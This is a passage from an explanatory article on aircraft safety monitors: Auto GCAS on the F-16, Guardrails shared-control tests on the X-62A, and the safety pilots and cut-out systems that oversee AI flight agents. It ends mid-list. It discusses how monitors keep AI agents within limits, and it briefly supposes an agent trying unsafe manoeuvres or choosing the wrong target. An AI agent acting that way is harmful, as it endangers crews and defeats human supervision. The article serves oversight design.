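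In Have Leash, the network's and selector's messages would have filled this gap. The gap mattered more on the Valkyrie, because a remote pilot has no moving stick to watch and no window to look out of. Bowers and Thomas recommended an unambiguous indication of the agent's status.

Their analysis also supports letting people adjust a monitor's limits. The Valkyrie would disable the agent at altitude and speed limits that the crew could not easily change, so the only way to test the cut-out in flight was to fly into the real limits. With adjustable limits, a team can set a practice boundary well inside the real one. Have Leash allows this, though it brings the risks that come with W12. Some of the Valkyrie's problems needed what the presentation calls "band-aids", mostly extra test procedures, because the design was already final.

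The closest known successor to Have Leash is HAVE HOLIDAYS, which took place in April 2026. The Air Force put another company's autonomous agent on the X-62A and tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. The public account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not cover what the crew could see of those rules or whether they could switch them off.

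## Auto GCAS: an F-16 system that takes control from the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service on US Air Force F-16s since 2014, whereas Have Leash may never have flown. Auto GCAS guards against controlled flight into terrain, an accident in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often while disoriented, overloaded or unconscious. The F-16 pilot is both the primary controller and the supervisor, so the person who needs the status signals is also the one whose commands the safety monitor rejects.

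These accidents accounted for a quarter of the fighters that the US Air Force lost over forty years, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012). The F-16 already had several warning systems, but pilots learned to ignore the ones that went off too often, and they missed some genuine warnings because they were disoriented or busy. Extra training did not help either. An analysis for the Pentagon in 2005–06 found that the accident rate had stayed the same despite the warnings, according to the history of the programme in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues).

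### From terrain map to fly-up

Griffin and colleagues, including Kerianne Hobbs of the Have Leash analysis, describe the software's main steps. Some details come from *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account on F-16.net by a reporter who flew in the test aircraft in 1998.

1. The navigation system places the aircraft on a digital map of terrain heights.
2. The software selects the terrain that the aircraft could soon reach. In straight flight this is a fan-shaped area ahead, and in a turn the fan leans into the turn. In a steep dive it is an octagon, because the aircraft could pull out in any direction.
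3. The software divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each. The result is a side view of the terrain ahead.
4. A simulation predicts the path of a recovery that starts now, with a roll to wings level and then a 5 g pull-up. The 1998 version allowed for the fuel remaining, the weight and drag of any weapons, and delays in the system itself.
5. The software lays the predicted path over the side view. If they touch anywhere, it commands a real recovery, which engineers call a fly-up.
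6. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. When the flight path points above the terrain, the pilot gets control back.

Auto GCAS uses the method from the runtime assurance tutorial in which the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre. Because the software tests the escape and not the current flight path, a pilot can dive straight at a mountain without triggering the system, as long as a pull-up would still clear it. Keeping only the highest point in each strip is cautious, because the software treats a peak off to one side as if it were directly ahead.

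The fly-up is violent. If the aircraft was nearly inverted with its nose down, the 1998 autopilot first pushed at minus 1 g, which threw the pilot up against the straps. It then rolled the aircraft at 180 degrees per second and built up to 5 g at about 4 g per second. Skoog, the Air Force's test director for the programme, warned the reporter that pilots would bang their heads on the canopy. In one demonstration, a data cartridge larger than a video cassette broke out of its storage case, hit the canopy and slammed onto a panel between the two cockpits. Auto GCAS switches abruptly from one controller to the other, without the gradual sharing of control that Air Force pilots later experienced in the Guardrails tests.

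Auto GCAS is unlatched, because it returns control as soon as the danger clears. This suits an alert pilot, but if the pilot is unconscious, nobody is flying the aircraft once control returns, and the system has to perform a second fly-up if the aircraft sinks towards the ground again. A latched design could hold the aircraft in a climb until the pilot responded, but it would also withhold control from pilots who were fit to fly after every intervention.

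### Three ranked rules

The designers worked from three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. Avoiding collision comes last even though it is the system's purpose. According to Griffin and colleagues, the system therefore goes into an inactive state if preventing a collision might damage the aircraft or keep the pilot from carrying out the mission.

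One reason is that some of the equipment is less reliable than the rest. The software that flies the recovery runs on redundant, flight-critical computers, but a designer may put the map and the collision prediction on ordinary ones. Monitors in the flight control system check that these components are working before allowing a fly-up. A fly-up based on a wrong position could cause an accident in an aircraft that was in no danger, much as automatic protection acting on false sensor data did in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

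The second rule also supports the third, because F-16 pilots can switch Auto GCAS off. If it interrupted them at low level, they would soon have it switched off when they needed it. The ranking does mean that some pilots will hit the ground in situations where a system that intervened more readily would have saved them. That tradeoff is reasonable if pilots would keep such a system switched off most of the time, which is roughly what happened with the warning systems.

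### The nuisance budget

To satisfy the second rule, the designers needed to know how late a fly-up had to be before pilots stopped seeing it as an interruption. In 1997 a joint US and Swedish programme measured this in flight. Pilots flew toward terrain under different conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated how anxious they had felt when they pulled up, which let the researchers identify runs on which a pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended.

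The pilots wanted a recovery to be both aggressive and late. How aggressive it can be depends on the aircraft, since a heavier or less agile one needs more room. The timing pilots wanted varied little, and a single equation approximated it. A pilot would accept an automatic recovery that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a maximum-performance pull-up would still clear the ground. Pilots consider a fly-up that begins before this interval, called the nuisance budget, a nuisance, and the aircraft crashes if the fly-up begins after it.

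In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues describe the system as acting when the "time available to avoid ground impact" reaches 1.5 seconds. This time counts down to the last possible pull-up. The budget is easy to misread as 1.5 seconds before impact, which is how the 1998 account describes it, but a diving aircraft is often beyond saving by then.

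Earlier attempts to define a nuisance had used height above the ground. A rough calculation shows why that failed. Take an aircraft diving over flat ground at 800 feet per second (about 470 knots), and treat the pull-up as a circular arc with a net acceleration of 4 g. The height lost in the pull-up is then

V²(1 − cos γ) / 4g,

where V is the speed, γ is the dive angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This leaves out the roll and the time it takes for the g-load to build, so the real figures are larger.

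| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in 1.5 s | Height at which the fly-up starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 75 ft | 210 ft | 285 ft |
| 30° | 665 ft | 600 ft | 1,265 ft |
| 60° | 2,485 ft | 1,040 ft | 3,525 ft |

A fixed pull-up height of 1,265 feet would be right for the 30-degree dive. The aircraft would pull up more than eight seconds before it had to in the 10-degree dive, but in the 60-degree dive it would start pulling up with about half the height it needed and hit the ground.

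The budget also shows why a warning could never have met the second rule. Niedober and colleagues cite earlier findings that even a pilot who is fully aware of the situation needs at least two seconds to react to a warning and begin a proper recovery. A useful warning therefore has to come at least two seconds before the last possible pull-up, which is half a second earlier than pilots will accept, so they would find it a nuisance. Automating the recovery avoids this conflict because it removes the pilot's reaction time.

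The rest of the 1.5 seconds has to cover the system's own errors. The position, the terrain map and the simulated recovery are all slightly wrong, so the designers make the system start the recovery earlier. If allowing for all these errors took more than 1.5 seconds, the fly-ups would become nuisances again. A more accurate map therefore makes the system more acceptable to pilots as well as safer.

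The budget is based on pilots who were alert and knew they were diving at the ground. Niedober and colleagues found that pilots leave themselves a larger margin when they are less sure of the situation, such as in turbulence or poor visibility. In those conditions, Auto GCAS will act later than the pilot would have chosen to. This won't annoy anyone, but a pilot who is still watching the ground may be frightened before the system acts.

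### What the pilot sees and hears

The 1998 test aircraft gave the pilot these signals, some of them on the head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight.

| Moment | Signal |
|---|---|
| About five seconds before a fly-up | Two chevrons (> <) appear on the head-up display and move towards each other |
| The fly-up begins | The chevrons touch, a "break X" symbol flashes and a voice calls "Fly-up! Fly-up!" |
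| The aircraft is too slow to climb well | A voice calls "Power! Power!" |
| The terrain is clear | A voice calls "You got it!" |
| The landing gear handle is down | The head-up display shows "Standby" |

The production system kept the chevrons, an anticipation cue that signals what the automation is about to do. In this respect they are better than the status messages in Have Leash, which mostly reported what a component was already doing. As the chevrons converge, the pilot can see roughly how long is left before the automation acts. "You got it!" marks the end of the intervention and makes clear who has control, which the Valkyrie's display failed to do for its remote pilot.

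In the 1998 version, a voice called "Power! Power!" to urge the pilot to push the throttle forward, so the system evidently could not do this itself. This would be a weakness if the pilot were unconscious, because the aircraft would have only whatever thrust was already set.

Failures are harder to signal than fly-ups. Chevrons appear only when the ground is close, so in normal flight the display looks the same whether the system is working or has stopped protecting the aircraft. Griffin and colleagues' design includes a message to the pilot when the system commands a recovery. In describing the health monitors, they explain how a fault blocks a fly-up, but not how the pilot finds out about the fault. An F-16 pilot can fly without Auto GCAS, so a failure message needn't be prominent, but it must appear before the pilot descends to low level.

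### Overriding a fly-up

Fighter pilots insist on final authority over their aircraft, and the test team at first let them override Auto GCAS at any time and in any direction. The team changed its mind because of the flight tests. Skoog told the reporter that even the slightest override in the wrong direction would take the aircraft below the minimum height the pilot had set. In some fly-ups, the aircraft lost hundreds of feet because of a 0.3-second override. This is plausible because in one demonstration the aircraft was falling at about 900 feet per second. At that rate, it would fall 270 feet during a 0.3-second delay, and it would need extra height to recover from a worse position.

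The team therefore settled on a more limited form of authority for the 1998 aircraft:

| During a fly-up, the pilot tries to | Result |
|---|---|
| Roll or yaw the aircraft | The system ignores the input |
| Pull harder than the system | The aircraft pulls harder, up to its angle-of-attack limit |
| Press the paddle switch at the base of the control stick | Auto GCAS deactivates |
| Push with 19 lb of force | Auto GCAS deactivates |

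The pilot can add to the recovery but cannot accidentally weaken it. To cancel it, the pilot must make a deliberate movement that a startled pilot is unlikely to make. The paddle switch is a monitor override, while the lock on roll and yaw gives the monitor authority over a human who is steering. Griffin and colleagues' later design must also be able to cancel the pilot's inputs at times.

The pilot still needs a way to cancel a recovery because Auto GCAS checks only for terrain and could pull up into another aircraft that the pilot can see. The Air Force was developing a separate system, Auto ACAS, to prevent mid-air collisions. Pushing forward is the riskier of the two ways to cancel, because a disoriented pilot who believes the aircraft is climbing steeply may push hard and cancel the recovery in the very situation the system is meant for. A 19 lb threshold helps prevent a light or accidental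 push from cancelling the recovery, but not a firm push made in error.

Skoog's description leaves open whether Auto GCAS stays off after the pilot cancels a fly-up. This matters if the pilot cancels a fly-up over a low ridge and then flies towards a higher ridge. If the system stays off, the display should keep showing that it is off.

The test pilots could also set the minimum height, which ranged from 50 to 6,000 feet in the demonstration flight. They could start a fly-up themselves by pulling the gun trigger, and did so whenever they were no longer comfortable with a run.

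### Where the protection ends

The 1998 system went into standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear, because a landing aircraft has to approach the ground. It also switched off when the refuelling door was open or the pilot selected alternate flaps. Griffin and colleagues wrote that the later version would have prevented every past F-16 accident of this kind, by which they meant accidents with the gear up.

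The Auto GCAS design that Griffin and colleagues describe also depends on satellite navigation and a terrain database. The first version, in the mid-1980s, used a radar altimeter, which measured the height directly below the aircraft and could not detect a mountain ahead. The terrain database solved that problem, but the system cannot protect the aircraft from anything missing from the database.

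Older F-16s presented a different obstacle because their flight control computers were analogue and had no software to modify. In 2012 there were about 1,400 of these aircraft, 400 in the US Air Force and 1,000 abroad. Griffin and colleagues proposed fitting digital modules into spare slots and leaving the original circuits unchanged. Two computers had been modified when they wrote, and one had passed its first environmental tests.

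### Tests and saves

In the autumn of 1998, a US and Swedish team flew the test aircraft 29 times and performed more than 350 test manoeuvres. During the reporter's flight, the test pilot flew a low-level course at about 200 feet and 520 to 560 knots, over power lines and around hills, without a nuisance fly-up. The Air Force did not buy the system then because the necessary aircraft upgrades cost too much. Upgrades between 2000 and 2005 solved this problem, and in 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered the services to halve their accidents. The Dutch aerospace institute NLR attributes the Pentagon's eventual decision to the money the system would save.

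A second series of tests prepared the system for service. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 103 flights before the 2010 handover to the fighter programmes, and an earlier report in the magazine counted 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries. Nearly all of the recoveries were deliberate, so they are better evidence that the fly-up works than that the system never triggers it unnecessarily.

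The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a rescue in May 2016, when a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the system rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it. In 2001, a pilot from the squadron that tested the system had died with a photographer in an F-16 without Auto GCAS. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the squadron's commander said that an automatic fly-up could have saved them.

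AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, one more of each than in an earlier AFRL count. These saves are stronger evidence than a survey because, in at least some of them, the pilot was incapable of recovering the aircraft. They don't show how often the system activated unnecessarily, how often pilots cancelled it, or how many aircraft equipped with it still hit the ground.

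AFRL's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents also needs careful reading. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of historical accidents. The figure therefore describes how well the system covers the kinds of crashes that happened before pilots had it, and it applies to future accidents only if pilots keep flying as they did then.

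Other air forces and services are adopting Auto GCAS because of its record. The F-35 received the system in 2019. The US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, as NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports.

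### What the test pilots thought

Before the system entered service, Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown it. They found that the pilots trusted it mainly because it gave no false alarms. The pilots also trusted it because it had worked in tests, because the chevrons helped them anticipate it, and because its wings-level 5 g pull-up matched their training. Pilots are less likely to fight a backup manoeuvre they recognise.

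Koltai and colleagues asked the pilots to plot their trust in the system against its capability, first as they remembered it from the start and then as it was at the time of the study. The 11 who completed the graph mostly began by trusting the system too little and ended just below the ideal line. The researchers attribute this partly to the scepticism that test pilots learn in training.

The pilots also chose the highest level of automation they would accept in Auto GCAS, on a ten-point scale that runs from a human doing nearly everything to a computer that acts alone and decides whether to tell the human. About 65% chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and must tell the human what it did. Of the 15 engineers Niedober and colleagues surveyed, 80% chose the same level. The result suggests that fighter pilots will accept a last-second recovery without a chance to approve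 it, provided they are told about it afterward.

These people had helped to develop or test the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the answers in its favour. Some of the pilots also thought that their colleagues would benefit from Auto GCAS but that they would not need it themselves. Pilots who think this way have little reason to leave it on. Rumour was another problem, as some people blamed the system for failing to save an aircraft that had never carried it.

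### The dispute over the chevrons

The test pilots who helped develop the system typically wanted the chevrons off by default in production aircraft, while those who tested it for operational use typically wanted them on.

Pilots do not like to lose control of an aircraft without notice. The chevrons prepare them for a violent manoeuvre and leave time to make a gentler one first. They also avoid the objection to warnings. A recovery that started five seconds early would far exceed the nuisance limit, but chevrons that appear five seconds before a fly-up leave the pilot in control and are easy to ignore. However, the test pilot removed them from the display for the low-level run in 1998 to avoid distraction.

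The argument against the chevrons is that a pilot who can see exactly how close the system is to acting can fly lower than before and use them to stay just short of a fly-up. Flying lower can have advantages in combat, and fighter pilots are trained to use every tool they have. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that Auto GCAS would change the way they flew. One said that he had flown lower, and more comfortably, because of it.

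This would undermine the 98% figure, which assumes that pilots don't change how they fly. A pilot who routinely flies close to the trigger point depends on the map, navigation and health monitors on every pass, though the designers meant these to matter only in a rare emergency. If the system then goes inactive without the pilot noticing, the pilot has already given up the margin that used to protect the aircraft.

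Removing the chevrons would not remove the temptation entirely, because a pilot may fly lower just from knowing that the system is there. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to separate the two effects. Pilots would fly with or without the chevrons, and the researchers would compare their altitudes with a baseline. They also suggested that test pilots might need the cue while they learn to trust the system, and that operational pilots might then do without it. The latter seems doubtful, because operational pilots are also new to the system at first and have to learn to trust it themselves.

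The Air Force followed up with a field study of operational pilots. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a four-year plan to record how the pilots' trust developed and what concerns and benefits they found in use, starting with visits to Hill Air Force Base in Utah. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's results. The pilots interviewed generally trusted the system, and reports of lives saved strengthened that trust. When it malfunctioned, they tended to blame the hardware. To the researchers' surprise, the interviews also suggested that the chevrons could change how pilots flew in operations, as the test pilots had feared.

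Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, analysed a separate, larger survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, conducted shortly after Auto GCAS entered service. The analysis related how useful and easy to use the pilots found the system to how they used it, and the results supported the model. Because the survey covered early attitudes and reported behaviour, it can't show whether pilots fly lower with the chevrons on. The Air Force could find out by using flight recorder data to compare the heights that the same pilots flew on similar missions with the chevrons on and off.

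## Guardrails: F-16 flight tests in which pilot and safety filter shared control

Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to intervene, then takes full control of the aircraft. Guardrails, a safety filter for aircraft and robots, intervenes earlier and takes control gradually. A modified F-16 flew with Guardrails on five flights in September 2024, completing 14 separately planned tests, called test points. In many of them, the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits Guardrails enforced on g-load, altitude or position. Singletary and colleagues, who developed Guardrails, published the results in March 2026 and reported all 14 tests as successes.

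The pilot and the filter often shared control at the same moment, so status messages like those planned for Have Leash would not describe the situation well.

The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. Guardrails can in principle supervise either an AI agent or a person, but a human was the primary controller in these tests. A pilot who is trying to break a limit is a hard test for a filter, arguably harder than an AI agent that is flying badly. But an agent may fail in ways that a test pilot wouldn't think of, and these flights could not reveal those failures.

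Andrew Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that turns this kind of research into products, so he has a commercial interest in a good result. But the team published plots of the pilot's commands, the filter's commands and the aircraft's response, so readers can check most of the claims.

### The blending rule

Guardrails calculates each command as a weighted average of what the pilot asks for and what the backup manoeuvre requires:

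command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

At λ = 0 the pilot has full control, and at λ = 1 the backup does. The weight depends on a safety margin, h:

λ = exp(−β · max(0, h))

The designers choose the constant β, which sets how close the aircraft gets to a limit before the filter has a noticeable effect. λ is close to zero when the margin h is large, rises to 1 as h falls to zero, and stays at 1 if h turns negative.

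The software simulates the backup manoeuvre, as Auto GCAS does, and h is the smallest margin along the simulated path, not the aircraft's present distance from a limit, as long as the manoeuvre ends in a safe state. An aircraft flying level 2,000 feet above the floor has a large margin, but if it were diving steeply at the same height and needed 1,900 feet to level out, h would be 100 feet.

When several limits apply, the software uses the smallest margin, so the designers have to put the margins on comparable scales. For the geofence, they converted distance into a normalised time to collision.

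The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. It turned the aircraft away from a fence while holding altitude, so the same manoeuvre served the fence, the floor and the ceiling. The software applied the g-limits separately from the blending, replacing any command above the upper limit or below the lower one with the limit itself.

Suppose that βh is 0.69, which makes λ about 0.5. If the pilot pulls for 5 g while the backup calls for 1 g, the aircraft receives a command for 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 g. The same pull has a different result at other margins (leaving the g-limits aside):

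| βh | λ | Result of a 5 g pull |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 4.8 g |
| 2 | 0.14 | 4.5 g |
| 1 | 0.37 | 3.5 g |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 3.0 g |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.7 g |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 g |

The optimising filter in the runtime assurance tutorial does not change harmless commands. Guardrails sets λ from the aircraft's state, regardless of the pilot's command, so near a limit it weakens even harmless ones. Because it applies the same λ to g-load and roll rate, a pilot close to the floor loses some control of roll as well as pitch.

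The blending rule is simpler to compute because it uses only the value of h. An optimising filter that used the same simulated margin would also have to calculate how h changes with each variable in the aircraft model, which becomes slow when there are many variables. The blending approach had already stopped a quadrotor drone from over 100 km/h before it reached a virtual fence.

### Attacking the limits

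The published tests ran from a single limit to all of them at once. Times count from the start of each recording.

| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard, asking for far more than 4 g | The filter's command stayed within the limit, but the measured load passed it by a fraction of a g |
| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them but bobbed up and down near the limits |
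| Geofence | Flew straight at the fence, then rolled towards it from about 35 to 60 s | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed there, with λ near 1 |
| Geofence and floor | Descended towards both at a pitch of about 5° | The filter banked the aircraft to about 60° and commanded 1 to 3 g, until the pilot took over at about 140 s |
| Geofence, floor and g-load | Attacked the fence twice, reaching the floor on the second attempt | The filter banked the aircraft to 75° on the first attempt and capped the pilot's pull-up at 4 g on the second |
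| The same three, for 10 minutes | Attacked the limits repeatedly | The fence and floor held, with slight g overshoots |

The overshoots occurred because the filter models the aircraft's response to a g-command as a simple lag, which never exceeds its target, whereas the real aircraft does. Slightly exceeding 4 g was harmless, since Auto GCAS routinely pulls 5 g. A designer who set the limit at the load that would damage the wings would need to leave a margin or model the response more accurately, and Singletary and colleagues suggest both.

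Keeping the aircraft within one limit can also bring it close to another. A level turn at bank angle φ requires 1/cos φ g, which is 2 g at 60 degrees and 3.9 g at 75 degrees. With a cap of 4 g, the steepest bank the aircraft can hold without losing height is about 75.5 degrees. In the run with all three limits, the turn away from the fence therefore used almost all of the permitted g, leaving very little for a climb if the pilot had needed one at the same time.

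The aircraft also lost a lot of speed in some of the tests. Guardrails did not control airspeed, and the researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent rapid losses. Until those limits are added, the pilot has to watch the airspeed while the filter enforces the other limits, possibly with a turn that slows the aircraft.

The takeover at 140 seconds is the only one the researchers describe, and they don't give a reason for it. They identify it from the point in the recording where the measured g-load stopped following the filter's command. Guardrails had evidently continued to calculate commands after the takeover. A display that relied only on Guardrails would have shown an intervention that was no longer reaching the controls. The message has to come from the component that selects whose commands go through, as it would in Have Leash.

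All 14 tests used limits that existed only in software. One was an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, more than three miles above sea level, so pilots could try as hard as they liked to fly below it. The results are good evidence that the filter can enforce a limit against a pilot who is deliberately trying to break it, when its sensors and software are working.

### Why the aircraft oscillated

Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down while the pilot kept pushing towards them. For example, when the pilot pushes the nose down towards the floor, the margin h shrinks and λ rises, which increases the backup's share of control until it levels the aircraft. Levelling out increases the margin, so λ falls and the pilot's input takes effect again. The clearest case occurred between about 250 and 300 seconds into the altitude test.

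Singletary and colleagues knew of two ways to smooth the slightly bumpy ride. They could have made λ rise more strongly near the limit, so that the backup had almost full control there, or chosen a more forceful backup manoeuvre. They did neither, because they gave high priority to the pilot's authority near the limit.

One of their stated aims for the altitude test was that the pilot should always keep partial control. They count this aim as met because λ stayed below 1 throughout, but the formula guarantees that whenever h is above zero, however small the pilot's share becomes. In the geofence test, λ was close to 1 for about 25 seconds while the pilot rolled towards the fence. At λ = 0.95, a pilot formally has partial control but would feel they had none, because demanding a roll of 100 degrees per second contributes only 5 degrees per second to the command.

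A minimum share for the pilot would be more meaningful, but it would break the safety guarantee. If the designers capped λ at 0.8 and a pilot at the floor commanded 0 g while the backup commanded 1 g, the combined command would be 0.8 g. The aircraft would accelerate downwards at 0.2 g and be more than 300 feet below the floor ten seconds later. A stronger backup command could offset the pilot's push, but the pilot could overcome it by pushing harder. The filter can guarantee the limit against any command only if the pilot's share falls to zero at the limit.

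Some remaining authority is useful even to a pilot who does not want to oppose the filter, because the pilot uses it to fly away from a limit. An aircraft flying level exactly at the floor has h = 0 and λ = 1, which leaves the pilot no control. The backup turn holds altitude, so under the rule as written the aircraft would not climb even if the pilot pulled back on the stick. In the tests, however, the aircraft always kept some margin, and λ fell quickly when the pilot flew away from a limit. At about 100 seconds in the altitude test, for instance, the pilot pitched down from the ceiling and soon had full control again.

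The choice of β involves a related compromise. If h is in feet and β is 0.002 per foot, the filter has a tenth of the control at 1,150 feet and half at about 350 feet. Raising β to 0.01 per foot shrinks those distances to 230 and 70 feet. This gives the pilot much more room to fly freely, but λ changes five times as fast with each foot of margin, which would probably make the handover rougher and the oscillation worse. Singletary and colleagues report that Guardrails became active relatively far from the floor and name this as something to improve.

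### What the pilot would need to see

The published account of Guardrails describes no cockpit display, sound or symbol that told the pilot what the filter was doing. It says that pilots commented on how the backup manoeuvre felt and that the team used their comments to tune it. The team also tried to change the g-command slowly and smoothly enough that the pilot felt nothing abrupt.

This smoothness makes the filter pleasant to fly with, but it makes the start of an intervention hard to notice. A pilot who pulls for 5 g and gets 3 g will probably notice, but one who pulls for 2 g when λ is 0.1 gets 1.9 g and almost certainly won't. By contrast, an Auto GCAS pilot can hardly miss a fly-up. A remote supervisor wouldn't feel even a large correction.

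A lamp marked "intervening" would be hard to design because λ is never exactly zero with this formula, so someone would have to choose the value at which the lamp lights. With a threshold of 1%, it would be on for much of a flight between a floor and a ceiling, and with a threshold of 50%, it would light only after the pilot had lost half the control.

A gauge showing λ would be better but could still mislead, because λ measures the filter's share of the control, and the size of the correction also depends on how far the pilot's command differs from the backup's. The following cases assume a backup command of 1 g and an upper limit of 4 g.

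| λ | Pilot asks for | Aircraft is told to fly | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 g | 2 g | 1 g |
| 0.9 | 1 g | 1 g | None |
| 0.1 | 3 g | 2.8 g | 0.2 g |
| About 0 | 6 g | 4 g | 2 g |

The gauge would read 90% in the second row, although the filter changes nothing there. In the last row, where the filter makes the largest correction in the table, the gauge would read zero because the g-limit works outside the blending rule.

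A sensible display would therefore show the requested and actual commands side by side on one scale, with λ next to them. The gap between the commands shows how much the filter is correcting now, and λ shows how much it could intervene if the pilot pushed harder. λ also rises before the correction becomes large, so it could serve as an early warning, much like the chevrons in Auto GCAS.

The display should also name the limit. A pilot who finds the roll response sluggish could suspect a fault when the cause is an altitude floor a few hundred feet below. The software already identifies the smallest margin to calculate λ, so displaying the name of the limit would take almost no extra work.

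A supervisor watching an AI agent has another reason to want these numbers. Repeated large corrections by the filter may mean that the agent is trying to do something unsafe, even when the aircraft's path looks fine. A human pilot would at least know what they were trying to do.

### The safety pilots behind the AI agents

The X-62A's older safety system, in use since the late 1990s, is much blunter than Guardrails. The Air Current describes it as a set of "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The Air Force replaced much of the aircraft's hardware and software in 2022 so that it could carry machine-learning agents, but did not change the safety trips. One purpose of limiting the g-load with Guardrails was to avoid triggering them.

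Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot with the AI agents. He told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting", because "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. A safety pilot has to wait a moment before judging whether the recovery is working. Meanwhile, neither the AI agent nor the pilot is flying, so a display that could show only "AI" or "pilot" would be wrong whichever it showed. A more helpful display would show "Recovering, wait" and then signal clearly when the pilot has the aircraft.

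Calspan (2022), which worked on the X-62A's experimental control system, says that a safety pilot is always on board during these tests. The AI flights of December 2022 were part of the Air Combat Evolution programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. Search (2025) reports in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agents had the same stick, rudder and throttle controls as a pilot.

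The agents flew 21 flights before the 2023 dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the two pilots on board switched between agents during those flights and never had to take control from one. In the dogfights, the safety pilots could disengage the agent independently, but Edwards Air Force Base says they never needed the safety switch. FlightGlobal reports that when the Secretary of the Air Force flew in the aircraft in May 2024, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the flight controls.

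This is a good record for the agents, but it is weaker evidence on whether a safety pilot could have stopped a bad one in time. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, which took part, gives the criteria for calling off an engagement. They included a separation of less than 1,000 feet or an altitude below 10,000 feet. Two aircraft 2,000 feet apart, as these sometimes were, and closing at 500 feet per second would reach 1,000 feet in two seconds and collide two seconds later. The safety pilot would have to recognise that the agent wasn't going to turn away, which would be hard because a competent agent might well turn at the last moment. A margin like the one Guardrails calculates would help with that judgement by showing whether an escape was still possible.

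In 2026, the agents took over more of the task. In February, Lockheed Martin announced that an agent had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A (Army Recognition, *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*, 2026). Students at the Test Pilot School had helped to develop and fly the agent (The Aviationist, 2026). In tests that ended in April, an agent used a live infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 27 times over eight flights (DefenseScoop, *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*, 2026).

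In the dogfight programme, the agent received the other aircraft's position directly from that aircraft, Search explains, so it could hardly mistake one target for another. Humans also locked on to the target while the agent flew. In the 2026 intercept tests, the agent locked on to the target itself, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. A safety pilot now has to know which aircraft the agent has chosen, as well as whether it is in control and working normally, because the agent could intercept the wrong aircraft without breaking any altitude or g-limit.

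Software from Singletary's company, 3Laws, returned to the X-62A in the same period. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that HAVE DREIDEL, one of the HAVE HOLIDAYS tests, tried out 3Laws software for keeping an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operator. This may have been the first time software descended from Guardrails supervised an AI agent on a fighter, but the public reports don't say whether it blended its commands with the agent's or replaced them. More elaborate X-62A tests are due to resume in early 2027.

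The Air Force has begun to fly AI agents on ordinary F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit. DARPA (2026) says the pilot changes between human and AI control "with the flip of a switch" and stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent. The switch makes a takeover simple and leaves no doubt about who is flying. It works this well only because someone is in the cockpit, but DARPA expects the tests to lead to pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft.

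### A monitor that only advises

Guardrails acts without the pilot's approval. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that leaves all authority with the pilot and only advises when to abort. The monitor is for test flights in which engineers do not yet know exactly how an aircraft will respond. Guardrails would be less reliable on such flights because it simulates its backup manoeuvre with one model of the aircraft.

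The researchers simulate the planned manoeuvre many times, with a different guess at the aircraft's characteristics each time, and collect runs that became unsafe and runs that didn't. In flight, the monitor would then work in four steps:

1. It takes the last three readings of the aircraft's motion and control surfaces, 0.05 seconds apart.
2. It predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead.
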